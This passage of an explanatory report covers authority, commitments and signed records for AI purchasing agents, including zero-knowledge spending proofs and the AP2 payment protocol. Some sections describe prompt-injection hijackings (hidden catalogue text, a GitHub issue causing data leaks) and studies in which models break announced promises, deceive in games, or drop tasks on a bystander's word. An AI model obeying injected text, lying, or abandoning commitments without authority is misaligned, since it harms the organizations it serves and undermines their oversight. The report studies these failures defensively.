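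| Approach | Evidence the supplier receives | Longer chains | Without a shared identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A token from the manufacturer's server | The server vouches for earlier links | Only after an arrangement between the companies |
| Delegation token | Linked tokens, one signed by the manager | One link, from person to agent | Yes, if the companies use verifiable credentials instead |
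| AIMS | A workload credential and OAuth tokens | Same limits as OAuth | Only once the supplier trusts the issuer's keys |
| x401 | Credentials that the supplier requested | Needs a separate format | Yes, if the supplier accepts the issuer |

Only OAuth is in wide use; the others are proposals or drafts. For a first order between organizations with no prior relationship, a plain verifiable credential signed with a company key is probably the most practical choice.

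### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical "unsanctioned transaction." A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy up to $20,000 of server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

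A signed grant would not have prevented this. The signature on a $20,000 grant remains valid after the company has changed its mind, just as a revoked identity credential can still pass verification. Kalyanasundaram lists revoking such credentials promptly among the open problems.

Short lifetimes help here too. In the server purchase, a 24-hour grant would probably have been enough, because the negotiation took days and the agent would have had to collect a new grant before closing. The drawback is that the company's issuing server has to be running whenever an agent needs a renewal, which reduces one of the advantages of offline credentials.

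With a status check at signing, the agent or the counterparty asks the company's server whether the grant is still valid just before the deal closes. This addresses the example most directly, because the server would have reported the $10,000 limit. If the server doesn't respond, the seller must choose between turning away a good order and accepting a possibly bad one. A short gap also remains between the check and the deal, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández observe that a request authorized at one moment may no longer be authorized by the time it is executed, so the check should come as late as possible.

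The company can also require a person to confirm any purchase above a threshold. If the threshold had been $5,000, the manager would have seen the final price and stopped the deal, even if the access system still had the wrong limit. Confirmation can also catch deals that are within the agent's limit but plainly foolish. But it is slow, and South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that a proposed OAuth-based method for getting these approvals can keep up with agents.

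With a clearance period, a signed deal becomes final only after a set time, such as two days, and either company can withdraw before then. The buyer in the example would have had time to notice the price. But the supplier can't safely start work on the order until then, and if delivery is due on 1 March, a two-day wait is harder to fit in late February than in January. Both companies must also have agreed to the period beforehand, or the supplier will regard a late withdrawal as a breach.

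Reid and colleagues also propose that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit. This gives people and monitoring software something to check and could expose two different readings of "delivery", but it wouldn't update an old limit by itself.

I expect a status check to be enough for most pump orders, with confirmation reserved for larger or unusual ones. If an order goes through on outdated authority anyway, the manufacturer may still have to pay under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, which can hold a company to authority it appeared to give.

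### Proving that a price is within a hidden limit

Another drawback of the chain is that it shows the supplier how much the purchasing agent may spend. A supplier that sees a limit of €20,000 and an order for 40 pumps can work out that the agent could pay €500 for each, so it has little reason to accept €450.

With the BBS+ variant of Zhou's certificates, the agent could withhold its limit and show the rest of its credential, but then the supplier couldn't tell whether €18,000 is within the limit. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent can use one to prove that its limit is at least €18,000 while keeping the limit secret.

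Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a proof of concept for authorization of this general kind. An agent sends a proof to a gateway, a server that decides whether to permit its request. The gateway also receives a public statement with four parts:

x = (id, h, n, t)

Here id is the agent's identifier, h is the hash of its plan, n is a nonce, and t is a time. The agent keeps four values private: its secret key *sk*, a random number ρ, its authorization attributes and the plan. The proof shows that these private values meet three conditions:

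1. Poseidon(*sk*, ρ) = id. The agent knows the secret behind its identifier. Poseidon is a hash function that suits zero-knowledge proofs.
2. SHA-256(plan) = h. The proof belongs to this plan and no other.
3. P(attributes, plan) = 1. The attributes and the plan satisfy the policy P.

The gateway verifies the proof and separately checks that nobody has used the nonce before and that the time is recent. In the pump deal, the supplier would run the gateway, the plan would be the order, and P would require that the order's price not exceed the limit in the agent's attributes. The pump policy is an illustration that the prototype did not test.

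On a desktop computer, preparing the private values took about 62 milliseconds, creating the proof took about 352, and checking it took about 309. These averages over 20 runs include software startup time, so the cryptography itself is faster. The proof was 805 bytes long. A delay of under a second hardly matters in a negotiation that takes minutes, but it would add up if an agent had to prove its authority before every small action.

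The prototype covers one agent and one gateway, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández did not test any delegation chain. They suggest that each link in a chain could prove that it grants no more authority than the one before, but leave the details to future work. For the pumps, the proof would have to show that the agent's limit is no higher than the manager's, and the manager's no higher than the company's. Nobody has independently audited the circuit, the fixed set of equations that encodes the conditions. The proof system, Groth16, needs a one-time setup that everyone must trust, and the company has to build a new circuit whenever the form of the policy changes.

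For a deal between companies, a more basic gap seems to be that none of the three conditions shows who set the agent's private attributes. Under these conditions, a purchasing agent could enter a limit of €1 million and truthfully prove that €18,000 is below it. The supplier would need a fourth condition, that the limit comes from a grant the manufacturer signed.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández themselves stress another gap, that the proof covers the plan but not what the agent does next. The supplier is fairly well placed to catch a mismatch because it receives the actual order. It can hash the text and refuse the order if the result isn't h, provided both sides write orders in exactly the same format.

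A supplier could also find the limit by asking for proofs at €19,000, €20,000 and €21,000 and seeing which one the agent can't produce. The agent should therefore give a proof only for the final price. If the manufacturer's server is online anyway, it can sign a permit for this one order at €18,000, which hides the limit just as well without a zero-knowledge proof.

### A valid signature on a deal nobody wanted

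Like identity checks, authority checks don't stop prompt injection. If hidden text in the supplier's catalogue makes the purchasing agent accept €495 a pump, it signs for €19,800, which is €1,800 more than it would have paid and €200 under its limit. The grants are genuine, the status check confirms them, and a zero-knowledge proof would also succeed. Every check in this chain concerns what the agent may do, and the manufacturer allowed it to spend that much on pumps.

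Security researchers have demonstrated such hijackings on other kinds of agents. Kalyanasundaram reports that in May 2025 they planted instructions in a public issue, a kind of bug report, on the software-hosting site GitHub. An AI assistant that read the issue leaked data from its user's private projects. The attack needed no flaw in the code because the assistant already had access to those projects. Reid and colleagues describe a test by Zenity Labs in which an injected instruction made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from the attacker's bot. Both tests show that attackers can redirect an agent's legitimate access, but neither involved a purchase, so they don't show how often such an attack would work on a payment agent.

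A purchasing agent is exposed in much the same way, because it reads text from strangers, has access to confidential information and can send messages. An attacker could inject an instruction to reveal the agent's spending limit rather than to change the price. A model that has been given the limit may comply, which would make the zero-knowledge proof pointless. The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the limit, like the private key, in the component that signs orders and out of the model's prompt.

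The signing component can also limit the damage when prompt injection compromises the part of the agent that plans, because it still enforces its own policy, as Bu (2026) argues in a message to the WIMSE mailing list. South and colleagues make a similar case for structured permissions, which bind a tricked agent as firmly as any other. Besides enforcing the spending limit, the signing component might refuse suppliers that aren't on an approved list, or prices more than 5% above the last order. With the last order at €450, the price rule would have blocked €495.

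Kalyanasundaram thinks that narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the damage from the GitHub attack even though the injection succeeded. This suggests giving the purchasing agent a grant for 40 pumps that expires after one order, rather than a standing power to buy €20,000 worth of equipment at a time.

Limits on individual agents do little to contain a company's total exposure when the same hidden text reaches all of them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) considers a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When one event prompts every agent to buy at once and each purchase is checked separately, the agents together overdraw the daily limit by a factor of 2.4, although none exceeds its own authority.

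The proposed remedy is a shared ledger. Before any agent commits to a purchase, a trusted program estimates how much the company could still lose on it after undoing whatever it can, and charges that amount to the common budget. A draft that the company can cancel therefore uses less of the budget than a signed contract. If each purchase counted for its full $50,000, the program would allow five and refuse the sixth.

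## What is a commitment, and who may change or cancel it?

Once each side has checked the other's agent and its authority, the two agents still have to promise something, and software in both companies has to keep track of who owes what. Research on multiagent systems, in which programs with different owners deal with each other, has worked on this problem since the 1980s. Its central notion is the *commitment*, an obligation that a debtor owes to a creditor. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, write it as

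C(x, y, r, u)

This means that debtor x commits to creditor y that if the antecedent r comes to hold, x will bring about the consequent u. The debt need not be money. The pump deal contains three commitments, and the supplier is the debtor in two of them:

- Delivery = C(supplier, manufacturer, manufacturer orders, 40 pumps arrive by 1 March)
- Payment = C(manufacturer, supplier, 40 pumps arrive, manufacturer pays the price)
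- Discount = C(supplier, manufacturer, 40 pumps arrive late, supplier takes 2% off per started week, up to 10%)

Small changes to the antecedent r can change what the debtor owes. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) gives an example in which the buyer commits to pay if the seller delivers by a deadline. If the manufacturer had promised payment in that form, pumps that arrived on 11 March would miss the deadline, and the manufacturer would owe nothing for them under that promise. A deal with a discount for lateness therefore needs a payment promise with no date in its antecedent.

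*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) uses an older form, C(x, y, G, p). Here p is the condition the debtor must bring about, and G is the *context*, a group whose rules apply to both parties and which can settle their disputes. For the pumps, G could be a marketplace or the two companies under a standing supply agreement. The newer notation leaves G out, but the context still affects who may cancel a promise.

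### From offer to payment

The table lists the steps in a commitment's life. The answers in the middle column come mostly from Singh's 1999 paper.

| Step | Who may take it | Example from the pump deal |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The supplier's agent offers 40 pumps by 1 March |
| Detach (the condition comes true) | Whoever makes it true | The manufacturer places the order |
| Discharge | Normally the debtor, by doing what it promised | The manufacturer pays |
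| Violate | Nobody; it happens when the debtor fails to do what it now owes | 1 March passes without pumps |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the rules of the context | The supplier backs out |
| Release | The creditor or the context | The manufacturer lets the supplier off |
| Delegate | The old or new debtor, or the context | Another pump maker takes over the order |
| Assign | The creditor, if it has permission, or the context | The supplier transfers its claim to payment to a bank |

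The supplier's offer creates the delivery and discount promises, both conditional. The manufacturer's order on 10 February creates the promise to pay and detaches the delivery promise, so the supplier now owes the pumps outright. The supplier violates the delivery promise when 1 March passes with no pumps. The lorry's arrival on 11 March detaches the other two promises, so the supplier owes a 4% discount and the manufacturer owes €17,280, which it pays.

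The supplier says it promised delivery by 15 March. If so, the same lorry discharges that promise four days early, the discount never comes due, and the manufacturer still owes €720. The notation can't settle which date is right, but it narrows the dispute to the date in one promise.

"Delegate" here means to replace the debtor with a new one, not to give an agent authority. In the 1999 paper the new debtor or the context does this, while in Singh's later work the old debtor does. Neither version requires the creditor's consent, which seems risky for a manufacturer that chose its supplier for pump quality. Singh's lecture slides in *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019) reduce the risk by keeping the original debtor ultimately responsible.

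#### Backing out

A debtor can end a promise by cancelling it, and a creditor can end it by releasing the debtor. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) makes the effect of cancelling depend on timing. If the supplier, who is the debtor, withdraws its offer before the manufacturer orders, the promise terminates without a violation. If the supplier withdraws on 20 February, after the order, it violates the promise. If the manufacturer releases the supplier at either time, there is no violation.

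The promise to pay stays conditional until the pumps arrive, so under this rule the manufacturer could cancel it on 28 February without violating anything, and the supplier would still owe 40 pumps. Singh's 1999 paper makes cancellation subject to the policies of the context, and one policy it describes lets a party cancel a promise only after another has been cancelled. The supply agreement could prevent the problem by stating that the manufacturer may cancel its promise to pay only if the supplier has cancelled its promise to deliver.

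Meneguzzi and colleagues also handle some complications of real purchases. A conditional promise can expire, as an offer does if nobody accepts it in time. A merchant who wants some money before shipping can ask for a deposit, which splits the payment into two commitments. A customer can pay $6 and then $4 toward a $10 debt if the rules of the trade allow instalments. Their examples concern split payments, but the same arithmetic would work for goods. If 30 pumps came on time and ten came late, the software would need a record of whether the parties had agreed to one commitment for 40 pumps or 40 commitments for one pump each.

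### What a message commits its sender to

Earlier designers of languages for software agents defined messages by the sender's state of mind. Under the standard from FIPA, a body that set rules for agent communication, an agent could properly "inform" another only if it believed that the other didn't already know the content. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, concludes that compliance is impossible under such definitions. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents built in different ways. The manufacturer can't check what the supplier's sales agent believes, and if that agent runs on a language model, the supplier may not be able to say either.

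A definition based on commitments avoids the problem. An "offer" message creates a promise with the sender as debtor and the receiver as creditor, whatever the sender intended. Singh illustrates the difference in *Commitments in multiagent systems* with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to each of the 120 passengers, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some of them not to turn up and compensates people if too many do. A passenger left at the gate has a valid complaint and doesn't have to prove what anyone at the airline intended.

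By the same essay's test, an agent complies if no run of the protocol ends with that agent as the debtor of an undischarged promise whose condition came true. An outsider with the definitions and the messages can apply this test without access to either company's software. *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2024) partly automates the test with rules that update the list of open commitments as messages arrive.

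The test does depend on facts from outside the conversation. Singh argued in 1999 that whether a debtor has met a condition depends on what has happened in the world, whereas Chopra and colleagues let an agent draw conclusions only from messages it has sent or received. The pumps' arrival therefore counts for the software only when a message reports it, perhaps a signed receipt from the loading bay, and a false receipt would give a false result. A smaller difficulty is that, under the rules of Berges and colleagues, a debtor discharges a promise by causing the promised event, so the supplier's software must treat a hired haulier's delivery as the supplier's own.

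The parties also need to agree which messages create commitments. Singh observes that a broker's quote for a share reports the last traded price, while a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. A quote between businesses may stay open for 30 days, and an airline fare for a minute. Each trade has its own conventions, and two agents that have never dealt with each other can't assume they follow the same ones.

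### Do real deals fit the form?

The examples so far have clear dates, quantities and prices. A deal that two language models negotiate in ordinary English might require the supplier to deliver "promptly", supply pumps "suitable for the site" and use "reasonable efforts" to avoid delays. Whoever turns these phrases into r and u has to make them more precise, and could easily write terms that neither company agreed to.

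Costantini (2014), in *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems*, reports a debate over whether commitments capture every form of communication between agents, and gives the example of a university that looks up applicants' school records in a government file. Similarly, a purchasing agent may need to check a supplier's credit rating, but doing so promises the supplier nothing.

Singh's essay suggests a reply, which is that a commitment should cover only what the other party relies on. A merchant who promises a particular cello string doesn't also promise to take the oldest one in stock, and adding that kind of detail would make compliance harder to check. Vagueness is also a problem whether or not anyone writes the deal in symbols. Singh thinks a business deal works only if the parties share an understanding of its terms. He mocks the idea that a company avoids liability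 for an offer by declining to represent it as a commitment.

The parties can also turn some vague terms into clear conditions by naming a judge. The 1999 paper distinguishes a promise to make the sky green from a promise to make it *appear* green to the creditor. Similarly, "suitable for the site" could become "the manufacturer's engineer approves the pumps within five days". Software can check for that approval, but the supplier would then depend on the engineer's fairness.

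This reply works well for most of the pump deal but poorly for "reasonable efforts", a phrase people choose because they can't foresee what will go wrong. The two companies could record the date, price and discount as commitments and leave the rest in prose for people to interpret.

### Who can tell an assistant to drop a promise?

The theory assumes that an agent knows which promises are open and who may release it from each one. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models do. They use the word *standing* for the right to release a promise. For a commitment c with creditor y, the people with standing are

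St(c) = {y} ∪ {anyone y named to decide on c} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy lets release c}

Rank doesn't matter by itself. A manager who outranks the creditor has no standing unless the creditor or the policy grants it.

The test took place in a simulated company chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something later, such as order 12 monitor arms once the quote arrives, and the assistant's scripted reply promises to do it. In most episodes someone then tries to cancel. This person may be the creditor, a colleague whom the creditor chose to decide, another colleague, the manager or a bot. They may say so directly, hint at it, claim to pass on the creditor's wishes or say the task has become impossible. In one variant the creditor cancels and a bystander then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. The test has 1,440 episodes, which cover 15 such situations, with and without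 a stated policy, after short and long gaps, for eight tasks in three wordings each. The researchers used two tasks for tuning and report results on the 1,080 episodes from the other six.

An assistant can wrongly drop a promise because someone without standing tells it to, which Wei and colleagues call *unauthorized release*, or carry out a promise that someone with standing had released, which they call *override*. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error but commit the second whenever someone with standing released one, so a test must measure both to show whether a model tracks standing.

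The table gives results for the six models without a stated policy.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without asking the creditor, after a direct or hinted cancellation by a peer or bot | Carried it out after the creditor's direct cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
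| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

The first column is the baseline. Llama forgot so many promises that its 61% in the second column shows nothing about standing.

Qwen3.5-9B usually lost track of cancellations. In the transcripts, it acknowledges the creditor's cancellation, then performs the task a few turns later when the condition comes true. The larger Qwen model almost never made that mistake, but it was far more likely to drop a promise on a bystander's word.

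OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol looks fairly careful in the table because it normally checked with the creditor after a hint or a bot's notice. When a colleague without standing told it directly to drop the task, it did so in 83% of runs. When the manager told it directly, it dropped the task in every run, although that case has no single right answer without a policy. One of the six tasks inflates the 83% a little, because its request to post an announcement omits the text. gpt-6.1-sol asked for the text, got no useful answer and never posted, even when nobody had cancelled.

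Most models also obeyed the bystander who revived a cancelled request, acting in 67% to 100% of runs. The exception was gpt-6.1-sol, which acted in 8%. In a purchase, an agent that behaved this way would order goods the buyer had just cancelled if someone else in the channel said to go ahead.

#### A ledger and a rule

Wei and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a policy paragraph under which only the requester, or someone the requester has named, may cancel a request, and the assistant must check with the requester if anyone else tries. The second was a ledger, which the assistant saw again after every message. The assistant had one tool to record a promise and its creditor, and another to mark the promise as open, released, done or on hold.

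They scored the models by *strict accuracy*, the share of episodes in which the assistant took the right action and, where necessary, told the creditor why it had dropped the task. These are the results for gpt-6-luna:

| | No ledger | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 29% | 43% |
| Policy | 49% | 83% |

With the policy alone, gpt-6-luna dropped fewer promises on a bystander's word, but it lost track of what had happened and carried out released promises in 49% of runs, up from 21%. With the ledger alone, it never carried out a released promise. But without the policy, it recorded a release in 42% of the runs in which someone without standing had spoken, and then acted on that false entry. With both the policy and the ledger, it recorded no such false releases.

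A separate experiment shows why the ledger needs to record each promise's status as well as the creditor's name. When gpt-6-luna was given a note of each open promise and its creditor, its overrides rose from 21% to 37%, apparently because the note still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding a line that recorded the release cut overrides to 3%.

The jump to 83% is the best result among the five models that got the ledger. Adding the ledger to the policy raised Qwen3.8-27B from 63% to 73% and Llama only from 35% to 40%, and only gpt-6-luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The setting was also artificial, with one English-language workplace, scripted messages, and only the creditor ever answering questions. Each model faced each situation just 36 times under each policy, and most runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched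 off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma made far fewer overrides, but without the policy both dropped more promises on a bystander's word.

In the pump deal, the creditor is a company, and many people can claim to speak for it. Suppose someone in the manufacturer's warehouse writes to the sales agent that the pumps are no longer needed. The experiment suggests that some capable models would drop the order, and the manufacturer would not find out until 1 March. But in a deal between organizations, the sales agent's model need not judge whether the sender can cancel the order. The supplier could accept a release only as a signed message, and ordinary software could check the signer's authority, as it did for the order, and then update the ledger.

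### Will an agent keep its word to another agent?

An agent can remember a promise and still break it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six classic games with three to five players. In one, each player chooses how many fish to take from a shared lake, and the lake collapses if the total is too high. Each model was shown every player's public announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and most departures would have increased the model's own payoff if the other players had kept their word.

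That figure is a poor guide to how models would behave in trade. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would likely break its own too, but they did not test this, and a model might reasonably treat an assigned promise as less binding. The games also lasted one round and had no penalty for breaking a promise, whereas a supplier that breaks one risks losing the customer and may have to pay. Some of the broken promises in the games also left the group no worse off.

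In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played six games over ten rounds. Each model first stated a private plan, then chose an action to announce, then acted. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the private plan, so the models had usually not intended to keep them. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. A sales agent's good behaviour in a test purchase is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it gets a better offer for the same pumps.

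The models also differed in how they treated announcements, some as binding and others as cheap talk, which obliges nobody. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If the supplier's agent writes "we will deliver by 1 March" to describe its current plan and the purchasing agent reads it as a promise, the manufacturer may turn down other suppliers. A shared definition of an "offer" would remove that misunderstanding, though the supplier's agent could still break the promise.

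## What must a signed record of a commitment contain?

The notation C(x, y, r, u) covers only a promise's two parties, its condition and its action. Software that tracks the pump order for a month needs more detail, and so does an arbitrator who reads the record a year later. The table shows a fuller record of the supplier's promise to deliver, with the late discount as its remedy. The example is invented and follows no published standard. The manufacturer's promise to pay would have its own record.

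| Field | Entry for the pumps | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | Delivery commitment, version 1.0 | Tells software which rules to read the other fields by |
| Nonce | 32 random characters | Distinguishes this order from a copy or a repeat order |
| Debtor | The supplier's legal entity identifier and credential, and its sales agent's public key | Shows who owes the pumps and whose key signed |
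| Creditor | The same details for the manufacturer and its purchasing agent | Shows who can claim them |
| Proof of authority | Hashes of both agents' grants, and the time of the last status check | Ties the deal to particular grants |
| Condition | The manufacturer signs by 12 February 2027, 17:00, UTC+01:00 | Lets the offer lapse if nobody accepts it |
| Promised action | 40 pumps at €450 each (€18,000), handed over at the manufacturer's loading bay | Settles whether arrival or dispatch counts |
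| Deadline | 1 March 2027, 17:00, UTC+01:00 | Fixes one moment for every computer |
| Evidence of performance | A receipt signed by the loading bay and the haulier | Determines which message counts as delivery |
| Remedy | 2% off the total price per started week, up to 10%, counted in calendar days until the last pump arrives | Fixes the cost of lateness |
| Who may release | The manufacturer's purchasing manager, by signed message | Tells the sales agent whose cancellation to accept |
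| Governing terms | Hash of the supply agreement and its definitions | Covers what the fields leave out |
| Replaces | Nothing | Links an amendment to the earlier version |
| Signatures | One from each agent's key, over all the other fields | Shows that both sides agreed to one text |

Because both agents sign a record that includes the hashes of their grants, the supplier can't later replace its sales agent's grant with a narrower one. A hash doesn't contain the grant itself, so both companies have to keep a copy.

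Without a time zone, a server in Shanghai might read 17:00 as local time and close the delivery window seven hours before the factory does. Without a nonce, the supplier could present the same signed record twice and claim that the manufacturer had ordered 80 pumps.

The loading bay's staff work for the manufacturer, which gains €360 from each further started week of delay until the discount reaches its cap. The haulier works for the supplier, which has the opposite interest, so the record requires both signatures. If either side refuses to sign, the software has no delivery date and people have to settle the date.

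### From ten days late to €720

The remedy entry is precise enough to compute:

reduction = price × min(10%, 2% × ⌈d ÷ 7⌉)

Here d is the number of calendar days from the due date to the arrival of the last pump, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The pumps arrive on 11 March, so d is 10. Ten divided by seven is about 1.43, which rounds up to two started weeks. The reduction is 4% of €18,000, or €720. The fifth week starts on the 29th day, and from then on the reduction stays at €1,800.

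The words "counted in calendar days" can change the price reduction. If the lorry arrived at 18:00 on 8 March, the pumps would be seven calendar days late, which is one week and a reduction of €360. If lateness were counted in hours, they would be seven days and one hour late, so a second week would have started and the reduction would be €720. The words "total price" and "last pump" also affect the amount. If 30 pumps came on time and ten came ten days late, a discount on the whole order would be €720, but a discount on the late pumps alone would be €180.

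### Why one order can have two hashes

Both agents sign a hash of the record, so their software must compute the same hash. These two lines describe the same order:

```
{"pumps":40,"price":18000}
{"price": 18000.00, "pumps": 40}
```

A hash function works on bytes, and the two forms of the order differ in their sequence, spaces and extra zeros, so their hashes would look unrelated. If the supplier's database stored the order in one form and later printed it in the other, a genuine signature would fail verification.

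*Canonical encoding* is a set of rules that gives the same content the same bytes every time. The rules might put field names in alphabetical order, remove optional spaces, write money in whole cents and allow only one format for times. If canon(R) is the record R in this form, each agent's software computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(canon(R)))

R leaves out the signatures, because a signature can't cover itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, has a similar rule. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a business leaves out the whole "ap2" field, which carries the payment authorizations, when it computes its signature. The rule still works when designers add to the field, but the business's signature doesn't protect anything in it.

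The other approach is to hash the exact text that was sent and keep that text. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this, and its implementers have to store each signed document in its original compact form to recompute the hashes in a dispute. A company that copies the values into its accounting system and deletes the original may be unable to recompute the hashes.

The schema should require software to reject any record that repeats a field name, because programs can interpret the same bytes differently. If a record contained two fields called "deadline", one with 1 March and one with 15 March, some programs would use the first and others the last.

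An amendment needs a new record, because editing the old one would invalidate its signatures. Suppose the two companies had agreed on 20 February to move the deadline to 15 March. Their agents would have written a complete new record with the new date, entered the old record's hash under "Replaces" and signed the new record. In the dispute, the supplier claims a due date of 15 March, so an arbitrator could ask the supplier for the amendment with the manufacturer's signature.

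Only the amendment contains the link, however, so the original record looks the same whether or not anyone has replaced it. A dishonest manufacturer could show the arbitrator the original and hide the amendment, so the supplier has to keep its own copy of the amendment. Two amendments could also name the same original, one with 8 March and the other with 15 March. The schema should therefore accept an amendment only if it replaces the latest version, and the companies need a way to agree on which version that is.

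### The Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 is a published schema for part of this job. Google announced it in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, reported that Google donated AP2 to it in April 2026 and released version 0.2 that month. The Alliance says one of its working groups, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is now developing specifications from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard. The protocol's sample agents use mock payment providers, so they demonstrate the message flow without moving money.

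AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model as a potential attacker. The user therefore gives approval on a *trusted surface*, a screen with no language model behind it, and ordinary code performs every check. A signed credential called a *mandate* records what the user authorized.

The two kinds of mandate are the Checkout Mandate, which concerns the goods and goes to the seller, and the Payment Mandate, which concerns the money and goes to the companies that provide and process the payment. Each can be *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, covering one finished purchase.

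| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Permitted sellers; permitted items and quantities, here 40 pumps | The cart that the supplier signed, and the cart's hash |
| Payment Mandate | Highest amount, here €20,000; permitted payees, payment methods and dates | The payee, €18,000, the payment method and the hash of the same cart |

If the purchasing manager is at the screen when the cart is ready, the manager approves the closed mandates directly. If the agent has to buy pumps overnight, the purchase has six steps:

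1. The purchasing agent drafts the two open mandates. The manager approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
2. The agent assembles a cart of 40 pumps, and the supplier signs it.
3. The agent's software signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that cart.
4. The credential provider, perhaps the manufacturer's bank, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
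5. The supplier receives the token and the Checkout Mandate. It checks the cart's hash and the manager's limits on the goods, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and signs a Payment Receipt. The supplier signs a Checkout Receipt.

According to AP2's overview, the supplier's signature in step 2 signals that the supplier will fulfil the cart. This signature is the closest thing in the protocol to a promise by the supplier.

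The €20,000 limit is in the Payment Mandate, so the supplier doesn't need to see it during negotiation. This is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, but it hides the limit only if the supplier doesn't process its own payments and can't read the mandate inside the token it passes along.

The signature on a mandate may also come from the company that provides the agent, rather than from the manager. The manager's device can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but AP2 also lets the provider show the manager the mandate and sign with the provider's own key. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the manager's consent.

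#### How the hashes hold a purchase together

When the supplier signs the cart, the result is a string of text called the checkout JWT (JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data). Both closed mandates contain its hash:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(checkout JWT)

Other hashes tie the remaining documents together.

| Link | Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout Mandate to cart | checkout_hash | Swapping the cart after approval |
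| Closed Payment Mandate to cart | transaction_id | Using a stolen payment approval for other goods |
| Closed mandate to open mandate | sd_hash | Claiming a different set of limits |
| Open Payment Mandate to open Checkout Mandate | conditional_transaction_id | Spending the pump budget on another task |
| Receipt to closed mandate | reference | Attaching a receipt to a different order |

The payment companies see the cart's hash but not the goods. One of them could find out what the manufacturer bought by hashing likely carts until a hash matched. AP2 counters this by requiring either a signature method with a random component or random data in the cart itself, so that the same goods give a different hash each time.

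The hashes don't stop the agent from using one open mandate twice, for instance to buy 40 pumps from each of two suppliers. Each supplier would see a valid mandate. The protocol forbids the agent from closing a mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, but a compromised agent may ignore this rule. The credential provider sees both payments, and the protocol allows it to refuse the second but doesn't require it to.

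#### Receipts and disputes

A receipt reports success or an error and contains the hash of the mandate it answers. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the cart's hash, verifies both mandates and matches each receipt to its mandate. The shared hash links the supplier's evidence about the goods to the bank's evidence about the payment. AP2 describes the result as evidence of what the user and each of the other participants saw. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents, who must hand them over or who decides the case.

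If the manufacturer denied ordering any pumps, these documents would probably settle the matter. They would help much less with the €720, because a Checkout Receipt shows that the supplier accepted the order and a Payment Receipt that the payment went through, but neither records the lorry's arrival.

#### What changed from version 0.1

The earlier version of AP2 had three documents, according to its overview. An Intent Mandate set the conditions for purchases made in the user's absence, a Cart Mandate recorded approval of a particular cart, and a Payment Mandate showed the payment network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In version 0.2, open mandates serve the function of the Intent Mandate, and the Payment Mandate authorizes a specific amount or sets limits on it.

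Version 0.2 also separates the two sides' signatures more clearly. AP2's guide to using the earlier protocol with UCP describes the Cart Mandate as the seller's signed offer, while AP2's overview describes it as the user's signed approval. Now the seller signs the cart, and the user or agent signs a mandate that contains it, which makes it easier to show which side agreed to what.

#### What a deal between businesses needs beyond a purchase

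AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the details of commerce, including the contents of the cart, to other protocols. A sample cart lists the goods, the price, "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". The supplier could add a sentence about 1 March and the late discount, and its signature would cover it, but software would have no standard field to use in applying it.

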